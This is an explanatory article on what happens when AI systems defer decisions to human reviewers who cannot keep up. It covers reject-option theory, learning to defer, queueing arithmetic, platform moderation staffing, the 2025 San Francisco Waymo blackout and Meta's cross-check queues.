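# What happens to items an AI system defers for human review when nobody reviews them

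## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to a person?

An automated system defers when it passes a decision to a person instead of making it itself. Social media platforms use deferral for posts that may break their rules, banks for suspicious payments, hospitals for scans that software cannot read with confidence, and developers of AI agents for actions that need someone's approval. In the usual design, the system accepts, rejects or defers each case. Deferral is meant for cases the system would often get wrong. It works only if someone reviews them, and in practice review queues overflow, cases expire and tired reviewers approve without reading.

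The Oversight Board, an independent body that examines how Meta enforces its rules, describes an example of this sorting in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). A user posted a picture on Instagram, which Meta owns, to raise awareness of breast cancer. The picture had the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top and contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. Meta generally forbids uncovered female nipples but makes an exception for educational and medical purposes. Its nudity classifier missed the context and removed the picture.

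Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a classifier gives each post a score equal to the probability that it breaks the rules, and that the platform automatically removes posts scoring above 0.9 and leaves up those scoring below 0.1. If the picture scores 0.97, the platform removes it without human review, which is roughly what happened. A better classifier that takes the heading into account might score it at 0.03, and the platform would leave it up, also without human review. If it scores 0.6, because the nipples make a violation more likely and the heading makes one less likely, it goes into a queue for a moderator. The range between the two thresholds is the defer band, and the share of incoming posts that fall in it is the deferral rate.

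Meta's eventual fix moved posts of this kind from the reject band to the defer band. The company improved how Instagram detects contextual signals about breast cancer, including text. According to the Oversight Board, over 30 days in February and March 2023 the changes helped send 2,500 more pieces of content to human review that Instagram would previously have removed. That figure counts posts that entered review, not posts that a moderator decided.

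### Where the thresholds come from

The values 0.1 and 0.9 need not be arbitrary, because they follow from what mistakes and reviews cost. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, a the cost of wrongly accepting a harmful post, b the cost of wrongly rejecting a harmless one, and d the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

- accept: p × a
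- reject: (1 − p) × b
- defer: d

Deferring has the lowest expected loss when d is less than both pa and (1 − p)b. The first condition requires p > d/a and the second requires p < 1 − d/b, so the defer band runs from d/a to 1 − d/b.

With a = b = 1 and d = 0.1, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9. A post at 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.6 if the platform leaves it up and 0.4 if the platform takes it down, so a review, with a loss of 0.1, is better than either. At 0.97, removal has an expected loss of only 0.03, so a review isn't worth a moderator's time. If the platform instead counts a missed harm as five times as bad as a wrongful removal (a = 5), the upper edge stays at 0.9 but the lower edge drops to 0.02. Where most posts score low, that small shift can add a great many posts to the queue.

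The band can also vanish. A system with no reviewer does worst on a post for which accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost, which is ab/(a + b) and occurs at p = b/(a + b). If a review costs more than this, no post is worth deferring. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) gives the general condition for the band to exist, which in the symbols used here is d(a + b) < ab. With a = b = 1, a review has to cost less than half as much as a mistake. The paper also allows the cost of a review to differ between harmful and harmless items, which is useful when reviews take time, because a harmful post that stays up while it waits continues to do harm.

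All of this depends on p being a fair estimate, mainly near the two edges. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a review costs 0.2 and the probability is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. An estimate that falls on the wrong side of an edge does matter, as with the Instagram picture. A classifier that is confidently wrong does not defer, so its worst mistakes may never reach the queue.

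### From unreadable characters to learned deferral

The cost argument is almost seventy years old. C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read printed characters, some of them blurred by worn type or electrical noise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognition as a statistical decision, in which the designer puts a weight on each possible outcome and chooses the rule with the lowest expected cost. In this literature a machine "rejects" a character when it gives no answer, so a rejected character corresponds to a deferred post, not a removed one. For cases where the rejection rate is set in advance, Chow proposed making as few errors as possible at that rate. A second paper by Chow, in 1970, analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections, and researchers still call the two-threshold rule Chow's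 rule.

Costs are often hard to put into numbers. Anyone who doubts this might try to set a price on an autopilot handing back control, an example from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Selective prediction, a design in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, gets around the difficulty by replacing the costs with a target error rate. Its standard definitions appear in El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier has two parts, a classifier f and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the model answers on input x and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities then describe its performance:

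- coverage = the average of g(x) over all inputs
- selective risk = the average of loss × g(x) over all inputs, divided by coverage

Coverage is the share of items the model decides itself, or one minus the deferral rate. Selective risk is the error rate on those items. If a model receives 1,000 posts, decides 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 2 percent. The 200 deferred posts don't count toward selective risk, whatever happens to them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) formulates the task as getting the highest possible coverage while keeping selective risk within a target.

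El-Yaniv and Wiener added a theory of how far that trade can go. They concentrated on the extreme case in which the model must never err on anything it answers. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples perfectly and answers only where all of those rules agree. The answers are always right if the true rule is among the candidates. With a finite set of candidates, the share of inputs on which the model has to abstain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With an infinite set, that decline is no longer guaranteed. For linear classifiers, they describe a bad case in which a model that must make no errors has to abstain on everything. Requiring a very low error rate can therefore mean sending a very large number of items for review.

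Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their method uses a trained network's largest output score as a measure of confidence. It ranks a set of labelled images by that score and searches for a confidence threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error among answered images under the target. In their experiments, this guarantee holds with 99.9 percent probability, as long as new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, using a network that got about 6.5 percent of images wrong when it answered for every image.

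| Target error | Error on answered test images | Coverage | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 6% | 5.7% | 97.8% | 2.2% |

Newer networks would do better at every level, but the trade-off between errors and deferrals matters more here. Cutting the target error from 5 percent to 1 percent multiplied deferrals by about five. On the harder ImageNet collection, with error guaranteed at 2 percent (counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses), the network answered for almost 60 percent of images and abstained on the rest. The experiment had no reviewer, so nobody looked at those remaining images, and the error count excluded them.

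Learning to defer brings the reviewer into the calculation. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, considered a model that can either predict or pass the case to a decision-maker, who may have information that the model lacks and may also be biased or inconsistent. Let s be 1 when the model passes and 0 when it predicts. The quantity to minimise is the loss of the whole system, summed over all cases:

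(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the person's loss

In Chow's setting the second term is a constant. Madras and colleagues proved that if the person's loss is the same on every case, their problem reduces to Chow's. If the loss varies, the model's uncertainty is not enough to decide whether to defer. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. It should ordinarily pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

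Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier together with a "rejector" that chooses who decides, using samples of the expert's past decisions. When the only aim is to avoid mistakes, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input. Their training objective is consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also follows this rule. Finding such an objective had been an open problem for tasks with more than two classes.

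Their formulation also allows a fee for each consultation, so it combines easily with the bands derived above. The cost of deferring becomes d plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. With a = b = 1 and d = 0.1 again, if the reviewer errs on 15 percent of posts, deferring costs 0.25 and the band narrows to between 0.25 and 0.75. If the reviewer errs on 40 percent of posts, the cost rises to 0.5 and the band closes.

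If there is no penalty for deferring, the best-scoring rule can use a lot of human time. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator who labelled CIFAR-10 images with about 95 percent accuracy. With their best method, the combined system reached 96.3 percent accuracy, against 95.1 percent for a rival that trained the classifier separately and compared confidence scores. But their method deferred 48 percent of the images, while the rival deferred about 21 percent. The extra annotations cost nothing on a benchmark, but a moderation team would need more than twice the staff to gain those 1.2 points.

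A good reviewer doesn't guarantee a good system either, because the outcome also depends on which cases go to the reviewer. In a test on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, the same researchers measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert with equal accuracy on both groups. When the confidence-score method combined the two, the gap rose to 0.449.

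### The two-threshold rule in content moderation

Moderation is a common example in this literature, and platforms use something close to Chow's bands. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes existing practice, drawing on two papers about Meta's systems. Several machine-learning models score a post, and the system combines their outputs into one estimate. If the post looks unambiguously harmful, the system removes it automatically. Otherwise, the system decides whether to admit it for human review. Lykouris and Weng interpret this as a static two-threshold policy that removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to moderators.

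In practice, a post can also enter review because a user reported it, whatever its score, or after the classifier has already removed it. Each review job joins one of several queues, where its rank depends on the post's predicted views, how severe the violation seems, and how long the review will take. An available moderator gets the highest-ranked job from a queue that fits their language and other skills. The moderator can keep the post, remove it, transfer it to another queue or return it to the same one, so a post may remain undecided even after a person has opened it.

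There is a reasonable argument for focusing review on borderline posts. In Lykouris and Weng's model, each type of post has an average harm, which is positive if posts of that type are harmful on the whole and negative if they are benign, and the harm of individual posts varies around that average. If this variation is normally distributed and equally wide for every type, posts from types with an average near zero are the most likely to be harmful when their type is benign on the whole, or the reverse, so a moderator's time does the most good there.

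The argument weakens when the scatter differs between types of post. Suppose one type has an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 2 percent of the first type are harmful, compared with about 31 percent of the second. Thresholds on the average would still send the first type to moderators and leave the second alone, because the first looks borderline and the second looks safe. Lykouris and Weng also identify a second weakness in fixed thresholds, which do not adjust to how many posts are arriving or how many moderators are on shift. The same score sends a post to review whether the queue is quiet or surging.

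### The assumption of immediate review

That second weakness comes from the classical theory. In the standard learning-to-defer framework, as Lykouris and Weng describe it, the algorithm can hand a case to a human for a fixed cost and gets the answer immediately. Each version of the theory makes this assumption in a slightly different form. In Chow's version, d is a constant that the designer sets beforehand. Selective prediction leaves abstentions out of the calculation. Learning to defer counts the person's loss on a deferred case as though the person had already decided it, which is true in the training data. Madras and colleagues note that after a case is passed on, "a decision must be made eventually", but their model has no term for when it is made or for the possibility that nobody makes it. Geifman and El-Yaniv come closest to the problem in an aside about a self-driving system that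 alerts the human driver to take over, "hopefully not sleeping at that time".

The simplification is harmless for the researchers' purpose of finding out which cases a machine should not decide alone, but not when the same thresholds run a live queue. In the platform example with a = b = 1 and d = 0.1, a certain and immediate review of a post with p = 0.8 costs 0.1, against 0.2 for removing it, so the rule defers. If the post stays up while it waits and moderators reach only half of such posts, the expected cost of deferring is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.8, or 0.45, more than twice the cost of removal. With these numbers, deferring beats removing only if moderators reach more than about 86 percent of the posts.

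The thresholds would be the same in both situations, because neither d/a nor 1 − d/b depends on the number of posts already waiting. For this reason, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed penalty for each deferral with one that depends on the length of the queue it joins.

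## Why do review queues outgrow their reviewers?

Items enter a review queue at a rate equal to the system's total volume times its deferral rate. They leave no faster than the available reviewers can decide them, which is the review capacity. When arrivals exceed this capacity, the excess builds up as a backlog for as long as the imbalance lasts.

Suppose a platform receives a million items a day and defers 2 percent of them, or 20,000, for human review. If its reviewers can handle only 18,000 a day working at full speed, the backlog grows by 2,000 a day and reaches 60,000 after 30 days. An item that joins the back of the queue then will wait about 3.3 days (60,000 ÷ 18,000).

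This platform's reviewers can keep up with a deferral rate of at most 1.8 percent, so a slight change in its thresholds is enough to overload them. Even if the platform then cuts the rate to 1.7 percent, which gives the reviewers 1,000 spare reviews a day, they need 60 days to clear the backlog that built up in 30.

User reports can also multiply the work. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), who all worked at Facebook, describe how this happened there. If two users reported the same post at different times, their reports created two jobs, and a report about a whole page could become separate jobs for individual posts on it.

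### What a deadline does to the backlog

Some systems put a time limit on deferred items. Suppose the platform drops any item that has waited three days, and reviewers always take the oldest item first. Nothing expires during the first 30 days. After that, reviewers decide 18,000 items a day and another 2,000 expire without review. Because this matches the 20,000 items that arrive each day, the backlog stops growing at 60,000.

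When arrivals stay above capacity and reviewers are always busy, the share of deferred items that nobody ever sees is:

1 − (capacity ÷ arrivals)

At a deferral rate of 2 percent, 20,000 items arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 18,000, so 10 percent go unreviewed. If the deferral rate rises to 3 percent, 30,000 items arrive each day and 40 percent go unreviewed. A longer deadline does not reduce these shares, because it does not give the reviewers more hours.

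The deadline determines the size of the backlog. By Little's law, the average number of items waiting in a steady queue equals the arrival rate times the average wait. Here every item waits until about the deadline, whether a reviewer then picks it up or it expires, so the steady backlog is the daily arrivals times the deadline in days.

| Deferral rate | Deadline | Arrivals per day | Steady backlog | Never reviewed |
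|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 day | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| 2% | 3 days | 20,000 | 60,000 | 10% |
| 3% | 2 days | 30,000 | 60,000 | 40% |
| 3% | 3 days | 30,000 | 90,000 | 40% |

A manager who watches only the backlog would see it stay at 60,000 items both with a 2 percent deferral rate and a three-day deadline and with a 3 percent rate and a two-day deadline. But the share of deferred items that expire is four times as large in the second case. A stable or short backlog is therefore weak evidence that a review team is keeping up.

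Turnaround time can mislead in the same way. If reviewers take the newest items first, the average turnaround for completed reviews will look excellent even while older items expire. The completion rate, which is the share of deferred items that a person decides before they expire, reveals the problem. It is 90 percent at the 2 percent deferral rate and 60 percent at the higher one.

That difference can decide whether deferral is worth doing. In the earlier example, a post with an 80 percent chance of being harmful stays up while it waits for review. Deferring such posts is better than removing them automatically only if moderators review more than about 86 percent of them. A completion rate of 90 percent is just high enough, but at 60 percent the platform would do better to remove the posts automatically.

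### Waits close to full capacity

If a team can review items faster than they arrive on average, its queue won't grow endlessly, but items can still wait a long time. The ratio of arrivals to capacity is called utilisation. At 90 percent utilisation, reviewers have a tenth of their time to spare, but items arrive at uneven intervals. A reviewer who has nothing to do for twenty minutes cannot save those minutes for the afternoon, when nine items arrive together. With less spare time, each cluster takes longer to clear, and the next is more likely to arrive before reviewers have finished.

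For one reviewer, with items arriving at random and review times that vary widely, the standard formula for the average wait is:

average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The denominator shrinks towards zero as utilisation approaches 100 percent, so the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula, and its equivalent for ten reviewers who share a queue, to reviews that average six minutes.

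| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes | 58 minutes |

Raising a lone reviewer's utilisation from 90 to 99 percent adds a tenth to the work and makes the average wait eleven times as long. The table also shows why small specialist queues back up first. When ten people can all review anything, items wait an average of four minutes at 90 percent utilisation. If each of the ten reads a different language, the same amount of work is split into ten separate queues and the average wait is 54 minutes, because a Portuguese speaker with an empty queue can't help with a backlog in Estonian.

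Some real queues are about this small. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union, including six for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian posts. It had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Six people each working 40 hours a week supply 240 hours, and a week has 168, so on average fewer than one and a half are on duty at any time. One illness or one national election could overload such a queue while the company-wide total barely moved. The International Network Against Cyber Hate's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found limited moderation capacity for smaller languages across the platforms.

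### How Facebook simulated its queues

Textbook queueing formulas assume that arrivals and capacity hold steady, and that capacity roughly matches the work. Makhijani and colleagues write that neither assumption held at Facebook in 2021. They built QUEST, a simulator that replays past review jobs, including how long each took, how many views the post got and whether anyone transferred the job to another queue. It also uses records of when reviewers logged in and which languages and violation types each could handle.

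The simulator let Facebook try out changes that would be hard to reverse, such as hiring or retraining people. In one example, reviewers in Texas handled one queue and had 1,660 hours available. A proposal to give them a second queue would have increased their work by 3 percent, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and raised their utilisation from 96.4 to 99.6 percent. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision would have risen about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). That is close to what the simple theory predicts, since the reviewers' spare time would have shrunk from 59 hours to 7.

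Makhijani and colleagues also tested two ways of assigning reviewers when there is too little capacity to review everything. They simulated 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C. Under strict ranking, reviewers worked on group A first, then B, then C. Under the alternative, group B received 40 percent of the picks, and A and C shared the rest. They scored each rule by "review value", roughly the bad experiences prevented for the effort spent. Strict ranking scored higher when capacity was low, because reviewers spent nearly all their time on the most important group. The alternative scored higher when there was more capacity, because reviewers spent some time on group C, which also held many valuable jobs.

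Ranking queues is sensible, but it concentrates unreviewed items in the lower-ranked ones. According to the paper, a queue can be "starved" if its reviewers are also eligible for a higher-ranked queue. An overall completion rate of 90 percent may then include one queue where every item is reviewed and another where hardly any are.

### Volume and staff on large platforms

Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for the second quarter of 2023, according to Lykouris and Weng, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. If a reviewer decides 200 items a day and works 20 days a month, the whole workforce can review 60 million posts a month, or 0.1 percent of the total. Deferring 2 percent, as in the example above, would have required 300,000 reviewers. At this scale the deferral rate has to be tiny, and raising it by just 0.05 percentage points adds as many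 reviews as half the workforce can do.

More recent figures show human review capacity shrinking at TikTok. The company removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports, 94.1 percent of them automatically and without human review. It had 3,738 human moderators for the region, 64 more than in the previous half-year but about 40 percent fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Moderators were involved in the other 6 million or so removals. They also review posts that they decide to leave up, which the removal count excludes, so these figures can't be used to work out how busy they are.

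Meta is reducing both the number of items it sends to human reviewers and the number of reviewers. Large language models had already replaced half of the company's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon cut back on the outside firms that supply moderators. Meta uses thousands of contract moderators and did not say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

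If the numbers of reviews and reviewers fall by the same proportion, utilisation stays the same but waits get longer. In the earlier example of ten reviewers at 90 percent utilisation, halving both the team and its work raises the average wait from four minutes to nine, because a smaller team copes less well when items arrive in clusters. A company that automates half of its reviews therefore needs to keep more than half of its reviewers to avoid longer waits.

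### Surges with a common cause

If each item's uncertainty were independent of the others, as assumed so far, the load on a large queue would be very predictable. With a million items a day and a 2 percent chance that each is deferred, the daily number of reviews would average 20,000, with a standard deviation of only 140. A team that could handle 21,000 a day would almost never fall behind.

But a single cause can make many items uncertain at once. Suppose a breaking news story accounts for 3 percent of a day's posts, and the classifier, which has seen nothing like it, is unsure about half of them. The story adds 15,000 deferrals, bringing the day's total to about 34,400. The team can review only 21,000, so it ends the day with a backlog of 13,400. On an ordinary day it has time for 1,000 extra reviews, so the backlog takes almost two weeks to clear. Makhijani and colleagues built QUEST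 partly to simulate such cases, including a rise in reports during an election and the absence of reviewers with a particular skill.

A review queue can outgrow its reviewers when many items share the same blind spot, even if staffing is based on an accurate estimate of the average deferral rate. Copies of one model are likely to share all their blind spots, so a fleet of identical driverless cars is especially exposed to this problem.

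### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants give advice, which the driving software can accept or reject, and don't drive the cars themselves. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

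One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at different times. Using invented request rates, suppose each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes a minute. The 70 assistants can answer 4,200 requests an hour and receive 3,000, so they are busy 71 percent of the time. Now suppose 800 cars are in a blackout and each tries to send a request every ten minutes. Demand rises to 7,000 requests an hour, or 167 percent of capacity, even though nearly three-quarters of the fleet is driving normally. The real overload would be somewhat smaller, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't reach the next dark signal, but that car can hold up the traffic behind it while it waits.

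In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic signals had failed by noon and that its cars coped well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to "markedly exceed" their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The county transportation authority (SFCTA), in its account of a later city hearing, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing counts stops, and one car could stop several times. The count also includes ordinary traffic delays, so not every stop involved a dark signal. Waymo's *Autonomously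 navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. The company later released the total but not the durations, so a stop that ended with the car driving on may have lasted two minutes or an hour.

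*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers the total a serious undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency.

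Three incidents affected the fire department:

- Firefighters on their way to the substation, sent at 2:18 p.m., found a Waymo car in the way and had to spend time moving it.
- A stalled car stopped an ambulance sent at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car blocked a fire engine or similar unit on its way to a building fire reported at 5:32 p.m. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was on hold by 5:45 and still on hold at 5:53.

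The remote assistance queue cannot explain all of this, because Waymo's timeline puts the obstruction at the substation more than two hours before the surge in requests. But the ambulance and building fire incidents happened during the surge.

Waymo had a separate hotline for emergency services, but the blackout overloaded that too. Dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. They had little time to spare because the city's emergency number received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day. The power failure had made the cars' decisions less certain, slowed the company's answers and occupied the people who might have moved the cars by hand. A backup queue adds little capacity in a crisis if it depends on the same conditions as the first. The hotline had also failed during a smaller emergency in June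 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Suspending service was the company's one quick way to reduce arrivals to the queue, and it did so almost an hour after the surge started.

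Before the details were known, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also be a cause, creating "spiraling delays" worse than the shortage of staff alone would produce. The order of the answers mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others, and a car in the middle of a jam could not move until the car in front did. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said they had since introduced a form of triage but declined to say when the company would have more capacity to respond.

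Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask less often at dark traffic signals. A sudden rise in requests at dark signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. In effect, it has narrowed the range of cases the cars defer during blackouts, so they decide more crossings by themselves.

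This will probably prevent a repeat of the same jam. It could make the crossings safer or more dangerous, depending on how often an assistant would have overruled the car, and a long queue isn't evidence of how often that would happen. The blackout setting also addresses only one common cause. Waymo has been expanding to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its cars keep meeting new situations they have no script for.

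## What happens to an item when its wait runs out?

During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited for a remote assistant to answer. Standing still was their default outcome, which is what happens to a deferred item while it waits, or once its time runs out, if no person decides. Every review queue has a default outcome, even if nobody chose it on purpose. These are the main possibilities:

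| Default outcome | Example | Who bears the error if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait indefinitely | A bank holds a suspicious payment until an employee checks it | The customer, if the payment is genuine |
| Accept | A platform leaves up a post that no moderator has reached | The people the post harms |
| Reject | A platform takes the post down | The author, and anyone who wanted to read it |
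| Apply the model's first decision | A platform does whatever its classifier decided before the review | Authors or readers, depending on which way the classifier was wrong |
| Stop the task | An AI agent abandons a job because nobody approved the next step | Whoever needed the job done |

While an item waits for review, its temporary status has the same effect as a decision. A held payment has not reached its recipient, and a queued post is either visible or hidden. A queue with a deadline therefore needs one default for the wait and another for when it ends, and the two can be opposites. Meta has run a queue in which posts stay visible while they wait and come down when their time runs out. In the United States, a gun sale can be on hold during a background check and go ahead when the time runs out.

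The organisation that runs the queue often suffers little from its errors. If a platform saves money on moderators and takes down whatever they don't reach, authors lose their posts, but they can at least see that the posts are gone and complain. If it leaves those posts up instead, the people harmed by them may never learn that a classifier had flagged them.

### How the default changes the defer band

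The defer band derived earlier, from d/a to 1 − d/b, assumes that someone reviews every deferred item. Now let r be the chance that a reviewer reaches an item before its time runs out. If every item has the same chance, r is the queue's completion rate. As before, p is the chance that a post is harmful, the costs of a wrong acceptance, a wrong rejection and a review are a, b and d, and the reviewer is always right. Assume for now that waiting does no harm. The expected cost of deferring then depends on the default:

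- default accept: r × d + (1 − r) × p × a
- default reject: r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × b
- default to the model's best guess: r × d + (1 − r) × the smaller of p × a and (1 − p) × b

If the default is to accept, the lower edge of the band stays where it was. A post with a low score would have stayed up anyway, so deferring it only adds a chance of catching a mistake. The upper edge moves, because the platform would otherwise have removed the posts there, and deferring them now means leaving up the ones that nobody reaches. Setting the cost of deferring equal to the cost of rejecting, which is (1 − p) × b, gives the new upper edge:

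(b − r × d) ÷ (b + (1 − r) × a)

With a = b = 1, d = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the upper edge of the deferral band is 0.95 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.63, compared with 0.9 when reviewers reach everything. A post at 0.85 falls inside the original band, but deferring it now has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.425 = 0.475, compared with 0.15 for removing it.

With a default of reject, the upper edge stays at 0.9 and the lower edge rises instead, because posts that the platform would have left up now come down if nobody reviews them. The table shows the best band for each default at several completion rates.

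| Completion rate | Default accept | Default reject | Default to best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.10 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.10 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.10 to 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.10 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |

A narrower band also gives reviewers fewer posts to check, which raises the completion rate again. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the default is to accept, and reviewers have time for half of the posts in that range. If the platform lowers the upper edge to 0.63, a third of the posts leave the queue and reviewers can reach three-quarters of the rest. At that completion rate, 0.63 is too low. The right upper edge is 0.7, where reviewers reach two-thirds of the deferred posts.

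The last column of the table doesn't change because, under that default, a deferred post that nobody reviews ends up as it would have without deferral. The condition for deferring is therefore the original one, which doesn't depend on r.

The results still get worse as r falls. For a post at 0.4, deferring has an expected loss of 0.1 if review is certain and 0.25 if it happens half the time, because the model decides the rest of the time and is least sure about posts in this range. This default guarantees only that deferring a post in the band is no worse than not deferring it.

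Even that guarantee holds only if waiting is harmless. If waiting adds a loss of w to every deferred post, reviewed or not, then deferring is worthwhile only when the model's best guess has an expected loss above d + w/r. The w is divided by r because only the fraction r of deferred posts that gets reviewed benefits from the wait. With w = 0.05, the band runs from 0.15 to 0.85 when reviewers reach every post and from 0.2 to 0.8 when they reach half. It vanishes when they reach one in eight.

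### Meta's two queues

Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts another human review after software or a moderator has judged that they break the rules. The company introduced it in 2013 and uses it to prevent mistaken removals, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when the Oversight Board studied the programme, so even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million errors a day. The Board's December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* describes two queues with different defaults.

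One queue was for users on special lists, including politicians, celebrities, news organisations and business partners. In October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages. When Meta's systems flagged a listed user's post, the post stayed up until staff made a final decision, which had no deadline. A regional team reviewed it first. If that team found a violation, a second team with more discretion reviewed the post, and the most difficult cases could go to senior leadership.

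A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts by US users and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days. Because no post expired, this queue could eventually have had a 100% completion rate, even though its decisions often came too late to matter.

Meta told the Board that most views happen when a post is fresh. If, for illustration, half of a post's remaining views happened each day, the post would have had 97 percent of its eventual views after five days, and removing it then would prevent only the last 3 percent. In one case, according to press reports, a Brazilian football star posted intimate imagery of another person without consent. The video stayed online for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and an internal Meta review found that people had viewed it 56 million times.

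The process also favoured leaving posts up, because it ended as soon as any reviewer found no violation. If each reviewer wrongly cleared a harmful post 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, 19 percent of harmful posts would stay up after two reviews and 34 percent after four. Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing mistaken removals more important than minimising views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship". In the notation above, Meta treated b as larger than a for these users. If that judgement was wrong, the harm fell on the people who saw or appeared in the posts.

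The other queue was open to posts by anyone. An algorithm picked flagged posts that seemed to deserve another look and ranked them by how sensitive the topic and account were, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the first decision was to be a mistake, and how many people the post would probably reach. These posts also stayed up while they waited, but if nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty, such as removal or a warning screen.

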